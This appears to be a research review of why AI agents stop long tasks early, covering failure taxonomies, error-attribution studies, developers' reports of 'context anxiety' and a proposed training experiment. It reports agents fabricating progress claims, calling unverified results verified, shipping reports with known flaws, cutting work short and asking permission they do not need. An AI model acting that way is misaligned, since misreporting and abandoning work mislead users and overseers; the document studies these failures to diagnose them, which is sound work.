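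A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. Four can occur at any length: problems in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions and planning errors. The other three mostly affect long runs. In "history error accumulation", later steps build on an earlier mistake. In "memory limitation", information has dropped out of the context, while in "catastrophic forgetting" it is still there but the agent ignores it. A run can receive several labels, but there is no category for stopping early, so the model would have to label an agent that quit after 12 of 40 features as a case of bad planning, forgetting or another of the seven.

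To check the labels, two experts independently read 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers would agree 20% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means that they agreed 69% of the time. The model's kappa with one of the experts was higher, at 0.84. The model may have matched that person's way of using the categories, especially as the procedure included a step to calibrate it, so the higher kappa doesn't show that it was more accurate than the experts.

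The claim that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks lengthen is stronger than the evidence for it. The paper's main breakdown pools tasks of all lengths, and the two memory categories and false assumptions together make up only 27.5% of the failures in it. Some increase with length also follows from how the categories are defined, since an agent can't forget an early instruction or run out of memory in a three-step task.

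### Where errors enter a run

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced each failure to its origin, the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the end of the run. They had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and record the origin, any evidence against the mistake, and any attempt to correct it. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failures in which people had already marked the decisive step.

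In the Who&When runs, the mistake that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty state.

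The 18% figure depends on how long the agent kept going after its mistake, so a mistake may appear early partly because the failed run continued far longer than the task required. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" spent the last 81 of its 98 actions waiting, so its mistake came no more than about 17% of the way through. If it had given up after ten turns of waiting, the same mistake could have come as late as 63% of the way through.

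Most of these runs were also short. The sample's 59 runs from automatically assembled teams of agents had a median of nine steps, so the results may not apply to jobs with hundreds of actions.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards could have caught each mistake. An independent judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored could have caught 74%, and fixing the task's requirements at the start could have caught 67%. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These judgements are untested, because the team did not rerun any agents with the safeguards in place. The team also has no figures on how well Claude's labels agree with those of human readers using the same instructions.

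### What "stopped early" can mean

Claude labelled 22 of the 95 runs as premature termination. The origins of these failures fell into 11 combinations of the stage of work and the kind of information or system affected. In eight runs the failure began with a wrong decision, in four with a fault in a tool or its interface, and in three with a fabricated fact. A developer who knew only that these runs had stopped early would not know what to fix.

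In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight combinations of model and scaffold. Each agent was meant to go from an initial idea to a reviewed report without human help. One agent, running on Qwen3.7-Max, stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no code, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction."

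Fei and colleagues labelled this run premature termination, which they define as "Giving up or raising exceptions at the first sign of execution friction". They classify the root cause as a lack of cognitive depth and adaptability. But the agent had met no execution friction, because it had not yet tried to execute anything.

Another run by the same model ended similarly. The agent started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results, and asked what the user wanted it to focus on next. Nobody answered, and the scaffold killed the job. Fei and colleagues labelled this run an environment interaction failure, with poor engineering robustness as the root cause. They explain that the agent had mistaken an automated test for a conversation. The same mistake would explain the four-turn run at least as well as giving up does. The behaviour also resembles GPT-5's tendency to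 ask whether to continue when writing software libraries.

A formal definition doesn't remove the ambiguity. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define premature termination as

premature = not goalMet(last output, endReq(H))

Here H is the whole history of the run, and endReq gives what the instructions require at the end, including the format of the answer. A language model decides whether the last output meets those requirements (goalMet). The formula doesn't depend on who ended the run, so an agent that chose to stop after 12 features and one that reached a time limit at the same point would both satisfy it. An agent that finished the work but left out a required part of its answer could also satisfy it.

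### How accurately readers find the decisive error

Researchers usually test this method by asking a model to find the step that people marked as decisive. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. In a test reported in *DeFA* (2026), a model that checked Who&When runs one step at a time found the exact step in 22–27% of runs and came within three steps in 59–61%.

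Coming within three steps is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the runs are short. About two thirds of the Who&When runs come from the automatically assembled teams, and those runs have a median length of ten steps. In a ten-step run, a guess of step 5 is within three steps of seven of the ten possible answers.

Bi and colleagues tested their own tool, AgentScope, against simpler methods. AgentScope turns a run into a graph of steps, checks the graph for each type of failure, and picks the failure that best explains the outcome. They also made a test set of 303 runs, AgentErrata, by inserting failures into runs that had succeeded, so the cause of each failure is known. The table shows how often each method found the exact step where the run went wrong, using GPT-5.1 without access to the correct answer to the agent's task.

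| Method | Who&When, shorter runs | Who&When, longer runs | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole run at once | 21.4% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Reads one step at a time | 25.4% | 24.1% | 1.3% |
| AgentScope | 25.4% | 22.4% | 31.4% |

Identifying the type of failure was also difficult. On AgentErrata, AgentScope identified the correct type out of ten in 46% of runs, compared with 18% for GPT-5.1 when given the whole run and the list of types. Using a more capable model did not reliably help, since GPT-5.1 was no better than the older GPT-4o in many of the comparisons.

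Some of the low scores reflect disagreement about which step counts. A failure can begin at one step, become visible at another and settle the outcome at a third. Who&When generally marks the step where the failure begins, while AgentScope looks for the step with the most influence on the outcome. In the study by Wang, Wen and colleagues, the step Claude identified as the origin of the failure matched the human label exactly in 40 of 88 runs and came earlier in 37. It was within one step of the human label in 66% of the shorter runs but only 45% of the longer ones.

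These tests treat human labels as correct, so they can't measure how accurate people are. Some of the labels are questionable. In 21 of the 25 longer Who&When runs where the scaffold made up the final answer after a content-filter crash, the human labels blame an agent other than the one that crashed. The blamed agent may have made a real mistake earlier, but the label omits the crash.

Readers classify failures more reliably when they have more than the transcript and only need to name the type of failure. Fei and colleagues let a judge agent inspect the code, data and logs as well as the final report. On 50 runs, it agreed with experts across 45 types of failure with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in a single pass. But the experts had refined the categories over five rounds on a sample of 50 runs, so agreement on new runs could be lower. Fei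 and colleagues also treat the group of categories that includes premature termination as less reliable than the rest.

### Why the training horizon never appears as a cause

None of these lists of causes includes a short training horizon, and adding it wouldn't help. Suppose one model was trained on 30-step episodes and another on 300-step episodes, and both quit after 12 features with the same closing message. Their transcripts could be identical. To tell whether training on short episodes caused the first model to quit, we would need to know what it would have done after training on longer ones, which its transcript doesn't show.

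The absence of training from the assigned causes is therefore no evidence against the short-horizon explanation. A "planning error" label doesn't rule it out either, because short training episodes may be why the model never learned to plan a long job. Other causes outside the run are subject to the same problem. Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds because similar patterns appeared in all eight model-scaffold combinations. But six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

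Researchers can test a suspected cause within a run by changing that part of the run. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that alters an intermediate state of a failed run and checks whether the failure disappears. If correcting a misread feature list at turn 20 lets the agent finish, the misreading was part of the cause. But the correction doesn't change the model's training, so it can't show why the model misread the list or whether training on longer episodes would have prevented the mistake.

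### What transcripts can measure

Transcripts are more useful for establishing the order of events, which a reader can record without settling on a single root cause. If an agent works without a mistake until it suddenly declares the job finished, accumulated errors can't explain why it stopped. If it marks ten unfinished features as complete at turn 50 and quits at turn 200, the false entry deserves attention first.

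Transcripts can also show whether an agent recognized that work remained. The Qwen agent that stopped after four turns reported finishing only the first of six stages, so it had not mistaken its hypothesis for a complete study. In 660 of the 800 research runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but delivered it without fixing the flaw. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in the system required the agent to revise its report after the review. A scaffold could add that requirement, but training that rewarded polished reports over correct ones might also produce this behavior.

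Transcripts can be used to measure the outcome of a controlled experiment in which the experimenter varies the suspected cause. For example, a judge that doesn't know how each model was trained could count premature completions after short and long training. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 20%, and the judge catches 80% of premature completions but wrongly flags 5% of other runs. It would report 35% and 20%. The measured difference would be 15 points instead of 20, but the judge would still correctly find more premature completions after short training.

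This works only if the judge makes errors at similar rates in both groups. Longer training may produce longer runs, which are harder to read, so people would need to check a sample from each group.

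## Developers' reports on deployed agents

Companies that build agents often describe in blog posts and user guides how their agents fail and which changes helped. A change that helped is better evidence of a failure's cause than a transcript alone. But these companies are describing their own or their suppliers' products, and they rarely report how often a failure occurred.

### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

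In September 2025, the start-up Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls it the first model the company had seen that was aware of its context window. The model started summarizing its progress and settled on fixes more quickly as it approached the window's limit. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the limit, even if it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety".

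Cognition first tried to override the behaviour with forceful instructions at the start of the conversation. These weren't enough, so it added reminders at the end of the prompt as well. Cognition also turned on a test setting from Anthropic that enlarged the context window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, but capped use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally.

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* suggests why this worked. At the start of a conversation, Anthropic's software tells Sonnet 4.5 its total token budget. After each tool call, it adds a message with the number of tokens used and remaining. With the larger window turned on, the stated budget is 1 million, so after 150,000 tokens the software would tell the model it had 850,000 left instead of 50,000.

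Cognition's remedy is close to an ablation. Below 200,000 tokens, the model can have the same task and the same text in its context under both settings, with only the stated budget changed. The shortcuts disappeared under the larger budget, so the model's estimate of its limit seems to have caused them. If the accumulated text had made the model lose track of the remaining work, the shortcuts should have appeared under both settings. A fixed habit of stopping after a certain number of steps doesn't fit well either, because a larger stated budget wouldn't make such an agent continue. Context degradation may still occur alongside this behaviour.

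Sonnet 4.5 may have learned during training to hurry, as Pardo and colleagues' work on visible time limits suggests. If it scored zero whenever it ran out of context, it would have learned to wrap up when little context was left. This is a conjecture, since Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored such runs.

Wrapping up near a real limit can also be sensible. If the scaffold ends the run when the window is full, an agent that stops to tidy up at least leaves working code. Anthropic's prompting guide for the Claude 4 models warns that Sonnet 4.5 may try to wrap up near the limit. If the scaffold compacts the context automatically, the guide recommends telling the model, which can then keep working indefinitely. A scaffold that compacts the context without telling the model partly causes the early stop.

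Cognition doesn't say how many tasks were left incomplete under either setting, or whether it kept the extra reminders after enlarging the window. The setting might also have changed something else about how Anthropic ran the model. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. It isn't clear why this would happen if Anthropic's software supplied the correct number after every tool call.

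### Compaction and context resets in practice

Anthropic observed the same behaviour in its own scaffold for long coding jobs. It found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 to do well on long tasks, and that context resets became essential. Anthropic explains that context anxiety can persist after compaction because the agent doesn't get a clean slate.

The model may have kept hurrying despite compaction because scaffolds usually compact the context only when the window is nearly full. Compaction then frees much of the window, but the agent seems to be running out of tokens before each one. Anthropic's reset scaffold started a new session for each feature, which would usually keep the agent further from the limit. The model may also have hurried because it could tell from the compaction summary that it had already been working for a long time.

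Resets also remove the old text, so their success doesn't show whether the problem was context anxiety or context degradation. Anthropic says resets address both. They make the scaffold more complicated, use extra tokens and slow the run, and the next agent depends on the quality of the handover.

The handover can be a serious weakness. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes and summaries to files without being asked, so Cognition considered replacing part of Devin's memory system with them. But the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when Devin relied on them alone. In some cases the model used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. Anthropic is more optimistic. Its prompting guide calls Sonnet 4.5 extremely effective at working out the state of a project from its files, and suggests considering a fresh window instead of compaction. The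 two companies used different kinds of notes, though. Anthropic's scaffold gave each new session a structured feature list, while Cognition tested the notes Sonnet 4.5 wrote unprompted.

For newer models, Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction as the main way to manage long conversations. Compaction and other ways of trimming the context may discard something the agent needs later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a full log of the run outside the context window, so the scaffold can retrieve earlier events when the agent needs them.

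Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* provides a summary instruction for developers who write their own compaction software. The instruction is to preserve the exact wording of decisions and constraints, the approaches the model has already rejected, and anything still unfinished. If a summary omitted the 28 remaining features in the web application example, an agent could stop early even if it had no tendency to hurry.

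### A newer model in the same scaffold

The engineer who built the three-agent scaffold reports that moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" context anxiety. Anthropic goes further in its post on its hosted service, saying that with Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight".

Neither post gives counts of early stops, and the comparison in the same scaffold is hard to interpret because resets should prevent most of them in any model. To measure how much the models differ, Anthropic would have to run both without resets and count how often each stops early.

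Even a clear difference would only suggest that something about the model caused it. Greater capability or longer training episodes could explain it, just as either could explain why Opus 4.6 no longer needed the sprints. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.5 differently on messages about the remaining budget.

The model's input may also have changed. Anthropic's current guide to context windows lists Sonnet 4.5 among the models that automatically receive a running token count, and Opus 4.7 and later Opus models among those that don't. Opus 4.5 is in neither group. If Opus 4.5 received no count, it lacked the input that may have prompted Sonnet 4.5 to hurry, and the difference between the two models could have little to do with their training. Giving both models the same count would test this.

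Showing a later model its remaining token count also seems to affect its behavior. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or cuts its own work short, most often when the scaffold shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where possible, or to tell the model that it has ample context left. This is a marked change from Anthropic's earlier guide, which compared a model without a token count to a contestant on a cooking show without a clock.

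Fable 5 is also far more capable than Sonnet 4.5, so greater capability alone has not eliminated the behaviour, though Anthropic now calls it rare.

### What laboratories disclose about training for long work

Anthropic says it trained Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 to use the token count to keep working until the end of a task, but Cognition saw nearly the opposite behavior. Training on a budget signal may therefore have taught the model to consider its token budget but not to judge when to stop.

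OpenAI and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, have also described training models for work that outlasts a single context window. OpenAI trained its Codex coding models to continue across compactions, and Cursor described training with summaries that the model writes of its own work. Episodes in this kind of training can be longer than the context window, so the size of a model's window is a poor guide to its training horizon.

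In these posts and guides, Anthropic doesn't say how long the training episodes were for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Fable 5. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether a model that stops early less often than its predecessor was trained on longer episodes. NVIDIA's published recipe does include its limits on turns, time and tokens.

Customers sometimes infer how a model was trained from how it behaves. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tool calls at once early in its context window and became more cautious near the limit, and inferred that Anthropic had trained the model to anticipate how much text its tools would return. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (July 2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says earlier models were trained to give an answer no matter what, so when they investigated a fault they reported the first plausible cause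 and stopped. If he is right, the problem came from what training rewarded rather than the length of its episodes. But Cognition did not train those models, and Alberti gives no evidence about how Anthropic did.

### Longer runs and the early stops that remain

Alberti also describes asking Fable 5 to work overnight and not stop until he woke up. He found that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress. He says that agents before Fable 5 could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour".

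That is hard to reconcile with Cognition's own September 2025 post, which said Sonnet 4.5 had made sessions of several hours dramatically faster and more reliable. Alberti may have meant work without any supervision. Still, the two accounts show that such impressions are weak evidence of how much longer agents can now work.

The overnight run doesn't show what made it possible either. Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part of Cognition's own coding benchmark, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model, so it may have made fewer mistakes that stopped the work. Working for eight hours also doesn't mean the agent finished the task, and Anthropic is likely to choose successes for the stories on its website.

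Anthropic warns in its user guides that, deep into a long session, Fable 5 can announce its next action and end its turn without taking it, or ask for permission it doesn't need. Fable 5.1 sometimes does the same on complex, unsupervised jobs. An agent building the 40 features might write that it will now start on the thirteenth, and a scaffold that ends the run at any message without a tool call would stop it there. The run would count as premature completion even though the agent's last message showed that work remained.

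Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 that it is working autonomously and that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. In the same instruction, developers are advised to tell the model to check its last paragraph for plans and promises and carry them out before stopping. According to Anthropic, much of the effect comes from the opening sentence about the absent user. This suggests that many of these early stops happen because the model treats an unattended job as a conversation, as GPT-5 seemed to do when it wrote software libraries. Training in which a user normally replies could produce this habit whether the episodes were short or long. Anthropic adds that the instruction may make the model less likely to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

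Early stopping remains a concern with newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* refers developers to guidance on finishing long tasks for Claude Fable 5.2 and on early stopping in long agent prompts for Claude Haiku 5.5. These warnings are credible evidence that the problem exists, since a company has little commercial reason to invent faults in its own models, but words such as "rare" and "occasionally" are too vague to show how common it is.

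Deployed agents can also keep going beyond what the user asked for, a failure OpenAI discussed in July 2026. OpenAI advises developers who use its GPT-5.5 model for long-running work to define success criteria and stopping rules, which could help keep agents from stopping too late or too early.

Anthropic reports that instructing Fable 5 to check every progress claim against a tool result from the same session "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them. If so, the model could usually identify which claims had support but didn't check unless instructed to. Anthropic doesn't give the rates with and without the instruction, so the result can't be compared with the false claims that Smyth and colleagues counted in file reviews. The result also doesn't show whether the instruction affects when the agent stops.

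## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Developers' reports can show that a change helped, but they rarely show why. Chen and colleagues also surveyed the research literature and found no controlled comparison that separates a model's own ability on long tasks from the help its scaffold provides. To fill this gap, an experiment must change the suspected causes in combination as well as one at a time, because several of the five explanations predict the same result from the same change.

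### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an agent's runs keep ending with 12 of 40 features built, and only one of the five explanations is true. The table shows what each change should do under each explanation. An asterisk marks an improvement that more than one explanation predicts.

| Change | Short training horizon | Weak planning or execution | Context degradation | Scaffold | Evaluation artefact |
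|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training episodes, same total tokens | Gets further* | Gets further* | Gets further* | No change | No change |
| Capped training runs left out of the update | Gets further | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Compact context | Gets further* | No change | Gets further* | No change | No change |
| Supplied plan | No change | Gets further* | No change | Gets further* | Higher score* |
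| Forced continuation | Gets further* | Works longer, builds little more | No change | Gets further* | No change |
| Larger budget | No change | Gets further* | No change | No change | Higher score* |
| Repaired grader | No change | No change | No change | No change | Higher score |

These predictions assume that each change is narrow. The plan appears once, at the start, and doesn't change the amount of work. Both context views include the same feature list, and the message telling the agent to continue doesn't repeat the task. Without these limits, many of the changes would also act as a checklist, so the scaffold explanation would also predict an improvement.

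Leaving capped runs out of the update is the most specific test of the training explanation because it changes only the trainer's scoring. The episodes stay as short as before, so the model gets no extra practice with long histories or careful planning. But the test can work only if many training runs hit the cap, and it would miss a habit the model learned because all its training tasks were small. Repairing the grader is an equally specific test for evaluation artefacts, and it needs no new runs because the experimenter can rescore the old ones.

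Giving the agent a compact context can't separate context degradation from a habit tied to the length of the run unless that context also includes the true number of turns. Forcing the agent to continue would have the same effect whether the cause was a training habit or a faulty scaffold, and only a change in training could tell those two apart.

The experiment has to measure when agents stop separately from whether they succeed, because planning aids can make an agent stop earlier or later. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold feature that has the agent write a plan and keep it up to date. With the smallest of the study's four models, this raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2% and cut the share of runs that ended before the agent had edited any file from 68.6% to 27.8%. With a larger model from the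 same family, the share of runs that ended before any edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%.

### The central experiment

The central experiment trains copies of one model on either short or long episodes, then tests them with a full or compact context and with or without forced continuation. The design is factorial, so it covers all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

The combinations matter because the benefit of one change can depend on another. Fan and colleagues compared several ways of trimming the context against a scaffold that ended the run when the window overflowed. Trimming raised average success on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 percentage points with a 32K-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128K-token window. Testing only one window size could have led them to conclude that trimming was essential or that it hardly mattered, depending on the size.

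The developer could use projects with 48 features as the long episodes. For the short ones, it could split each project into four pieces of 12 features and start each piece from working code for the earlier features. Both copies would then train on the same features and about the same number of tokens, unlike the models in the main comparison by Dang and colleagues. The short set would still contain four times as many episode endings. A control copy trained on a quarter of the short pieces would have as many endings as the long-trained copy, which would help show whether the number of endings matters. The developer also has to treat capped runs the same way for every copy, because that choice alone can reverse what an agent learns about stopping.

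Each context view needs its own trained copies, because Nie and colleagues found that models trained in a compact view could fail completely in the full one. Models in *Orchard* (2026) also did worse when the scaffold changed, solving 53.5–57.9% of coding tasks in the scaffold they had trained in and 19.0–28.0% in a different one. The experiment therefore needs at least four trained copies, one for each combination of episode length and context view. Testing each copy in its own view under both stopping rules gives the eight conditions.

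The compact view must keep everything that the remaining work requires. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* varied both the number of steps and how much of the history the agent saw, using generated tasks whose steps were all alike. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with a shortened one. The paper concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed some of the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent may have lost information it needed.

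The test projects could have 6, 12, 24 or 40 features, drawn at random from one pool so that later features are no harder than earlier ones. Kim and colleagues achieved this with puzzles, but the features of a real application often depend on one another, which could make later ones harder. The experimenter can check for this by starting fresh agents at features 3, 13 and 33 of a correctly built application. If the agents succeed at the next feature equally often from all three points, the projects differ in length but not in difficulty per step.

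For every run, the experimenter records how many features worked when the agent first tried to stop, how many worked at the end, and what the agent claimed. The first attempt to stop counts as voluntary stopping, even if forced continuation then sends the agent back to work. The success rate alone would not show that an agent quits less often but runs out of time more often.

### What the 12-of-40 agent would do

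The experimenter should open the application before training anything. If features 13 to 40 work, the grader is wrong and the agent did not stop early.

If training on short pieces caused the early stop, the copies trained on 12-feature pieces should try to stop near feature 12 in both context views, provided the compact view states the number of turns. The copies trained on 48-feature projects should continue past that point, and a copy trained on 24-feature pieces should stop near feature 24. Training on longer projects could also reduce context degradation, but context degradation would not explain why the stopping point matched the training length so closely.

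If accumulated text caused the early stop, the copy trained on short pieces should reach feature 40 in the compact view, even when the number of turns is stated. If the scaffold caused it, even the copies trained on long projects would sometimes write a closing message too soon, and forcing them to continue would get them to feature 40.

By contrast, an agent that lacks the ability to do the work would use many more turns when forced to continue, without adding many working features. The experimenter could then give the agent a plan and repeat those runs. If it still failed, execution would be a more likely problem than planning.

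### Dividing the credit when remedies overlap

More than one of these patterns may appear at once. The table gives an invented example in which longer training and a compact context both help. It shows the share of runs that end with all 40 features working.

| Invented success rates | Full context | Compact context |
|---|---|---|
| Short training | 20% | 55% |
| Long training | 60% | 70% |

Long training adds 40 points if the developer changes it first, but only 15 if the context is already compact. Compact context adds 35 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each contribution over the possible orders:

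training: (40 + 15) / 2 = 27.5 points

context: (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5 points

The two shares add up to the full gain of 50 points, but they don't identify a single cause of the failures. In the simplest pattern that fits the table, 20 of every 100 runs succeed in all four conditions and 30 fail in all four. Another 15 succeed only with long training, 10 succeed only with a compact context, and 25 succeed with either change.

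Those 25 runs fail only when short training and a full context occur together. Changing either one would prevent the failure, so both are causes, and more data wouldn't single out one as the real cause. The Shapley value splits the 25 points evenly between them by convention. A developer deciding what to do would learn more from the four success rates. A compact context alone provides 35 of the 50 points, so if it is cheap, the developer only has to decide whether the other 15 points justify the cost of longer training.

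*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) has already divided credit this way among the parts of a scaffold, by testing all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning had a value of −0.029. The agents took at most four reasoning steps, so planning may well be worth more on long tasks. The results also depended on the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount, although each comparison used a single random seed.

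*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the same method to an agent's planning, reasoning and action modules. It finds that planning and reasoning matter most in tasks such as online shopping, while action matters most in mathematics. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) uses a simpler method that doesn't require testing every combination. It measures the gain from improving one part of the scaffold alone and the loss from removing that improvement from the complete set. In the invented example, the gain for training would be 40 and the loss 15. The paper finds that improving all the parts together gains far less than the sum of the separate gains. Overlap may not be the only reason, because the parts also had to share one optimisation budget.

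None of these three works includes training length among the parts. Dan and colleagues divided the variance in scores between models and scaffolds, but this measures how much scores differ among the particular models and scaffolds tested, not how many failures a given change would prevent.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Telling a success rate of 20% from one of 40% takes about 80 independent runs per condition. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The calculation is

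n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

Each of the eight conditions needs 80 runs at every task length, for a total of 640 runs per length. Eighty runs is more than one pass through the 46 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. A second pass adds less information than 46 new tasks would, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Dividing the credit can take far more runs. By the same method, confirming that the two remedies in the invented example overlap would take about 110 runs per condition. Showing that training deserves more credit than context would take about 1,500 runs per condition, because the experiment would have to detect a difference of only 5 points. This is the difference between their Shapley values, which equals the difference between the 60% and 55% success rates.

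The developer would also need to train several copies on short episodes and several on long ones, because two copies trained the same way can behave differently due to chance in training. With only one copy of each kind, even thousands of test runs can show only that those two copies differ, not that episode length caused the difference.

Many existing comparisons of scaffolds are too small to detect moderate effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds and also repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. They calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

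Larger benchmarks still need repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single pass could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 passes through the 500 tasks, and a 1-point gain about 36. An experimenter can run a small pilot, then use the method in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* to project how much reliability would improve with more data.

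### What outsiders can test

Outside researchers can change a closed model's context, plan, scaffold and budget, and they can repair the grader of a public benchmark. Starace, an independent researcher, completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs on closed models and lost most of the rest to a fault in the provider's software.

Outsiders have also tested closed models in scaffolds that the models' developers didn't build. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three other scaffolds, using four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the three raised any model's success rate, and the rate fell clearly in 5 of the 12 comparisons.

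Scaffolds with similar success rates can fail in different ways. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested three scaffolds, each with two models, on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. An outsider testing explanations for early stopping should therefore record how each run ended.

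Doing so can help trace a difference in success to one scaffold rule. Liu and Han found that one open model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks. When a reply reached its length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at such a cut-off, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. That fits the suspected cause, although a difference of this size could still be due to chance.

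Only the developer can change the length of a closed model's training episodes or the way its trainer scores capped runs. Outsiders can still test whether longer training is necessary. If a compact context and forced continuation get the agent to feature 40, longer training isn't necessary, though it might also have worked. If none of the outsiders' changes gets the agent past feature 12, the cause could be short training or a lack of ability. Outsiders can run the whole experiment on an open model, but the results may not apply to a much larger closed one.

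A developer could reduce the training time by starting every copy from the same partly trained model and varying only the last stage of training. In Dang and colleagues' work, a second stage on half of the long runs took 17.5 hours, about a third as long as full-length training from the start. A developer that doesn't run the experiment could still publish the lengths of its training episodes, and outsiders could compare them with the points where the agent stops.
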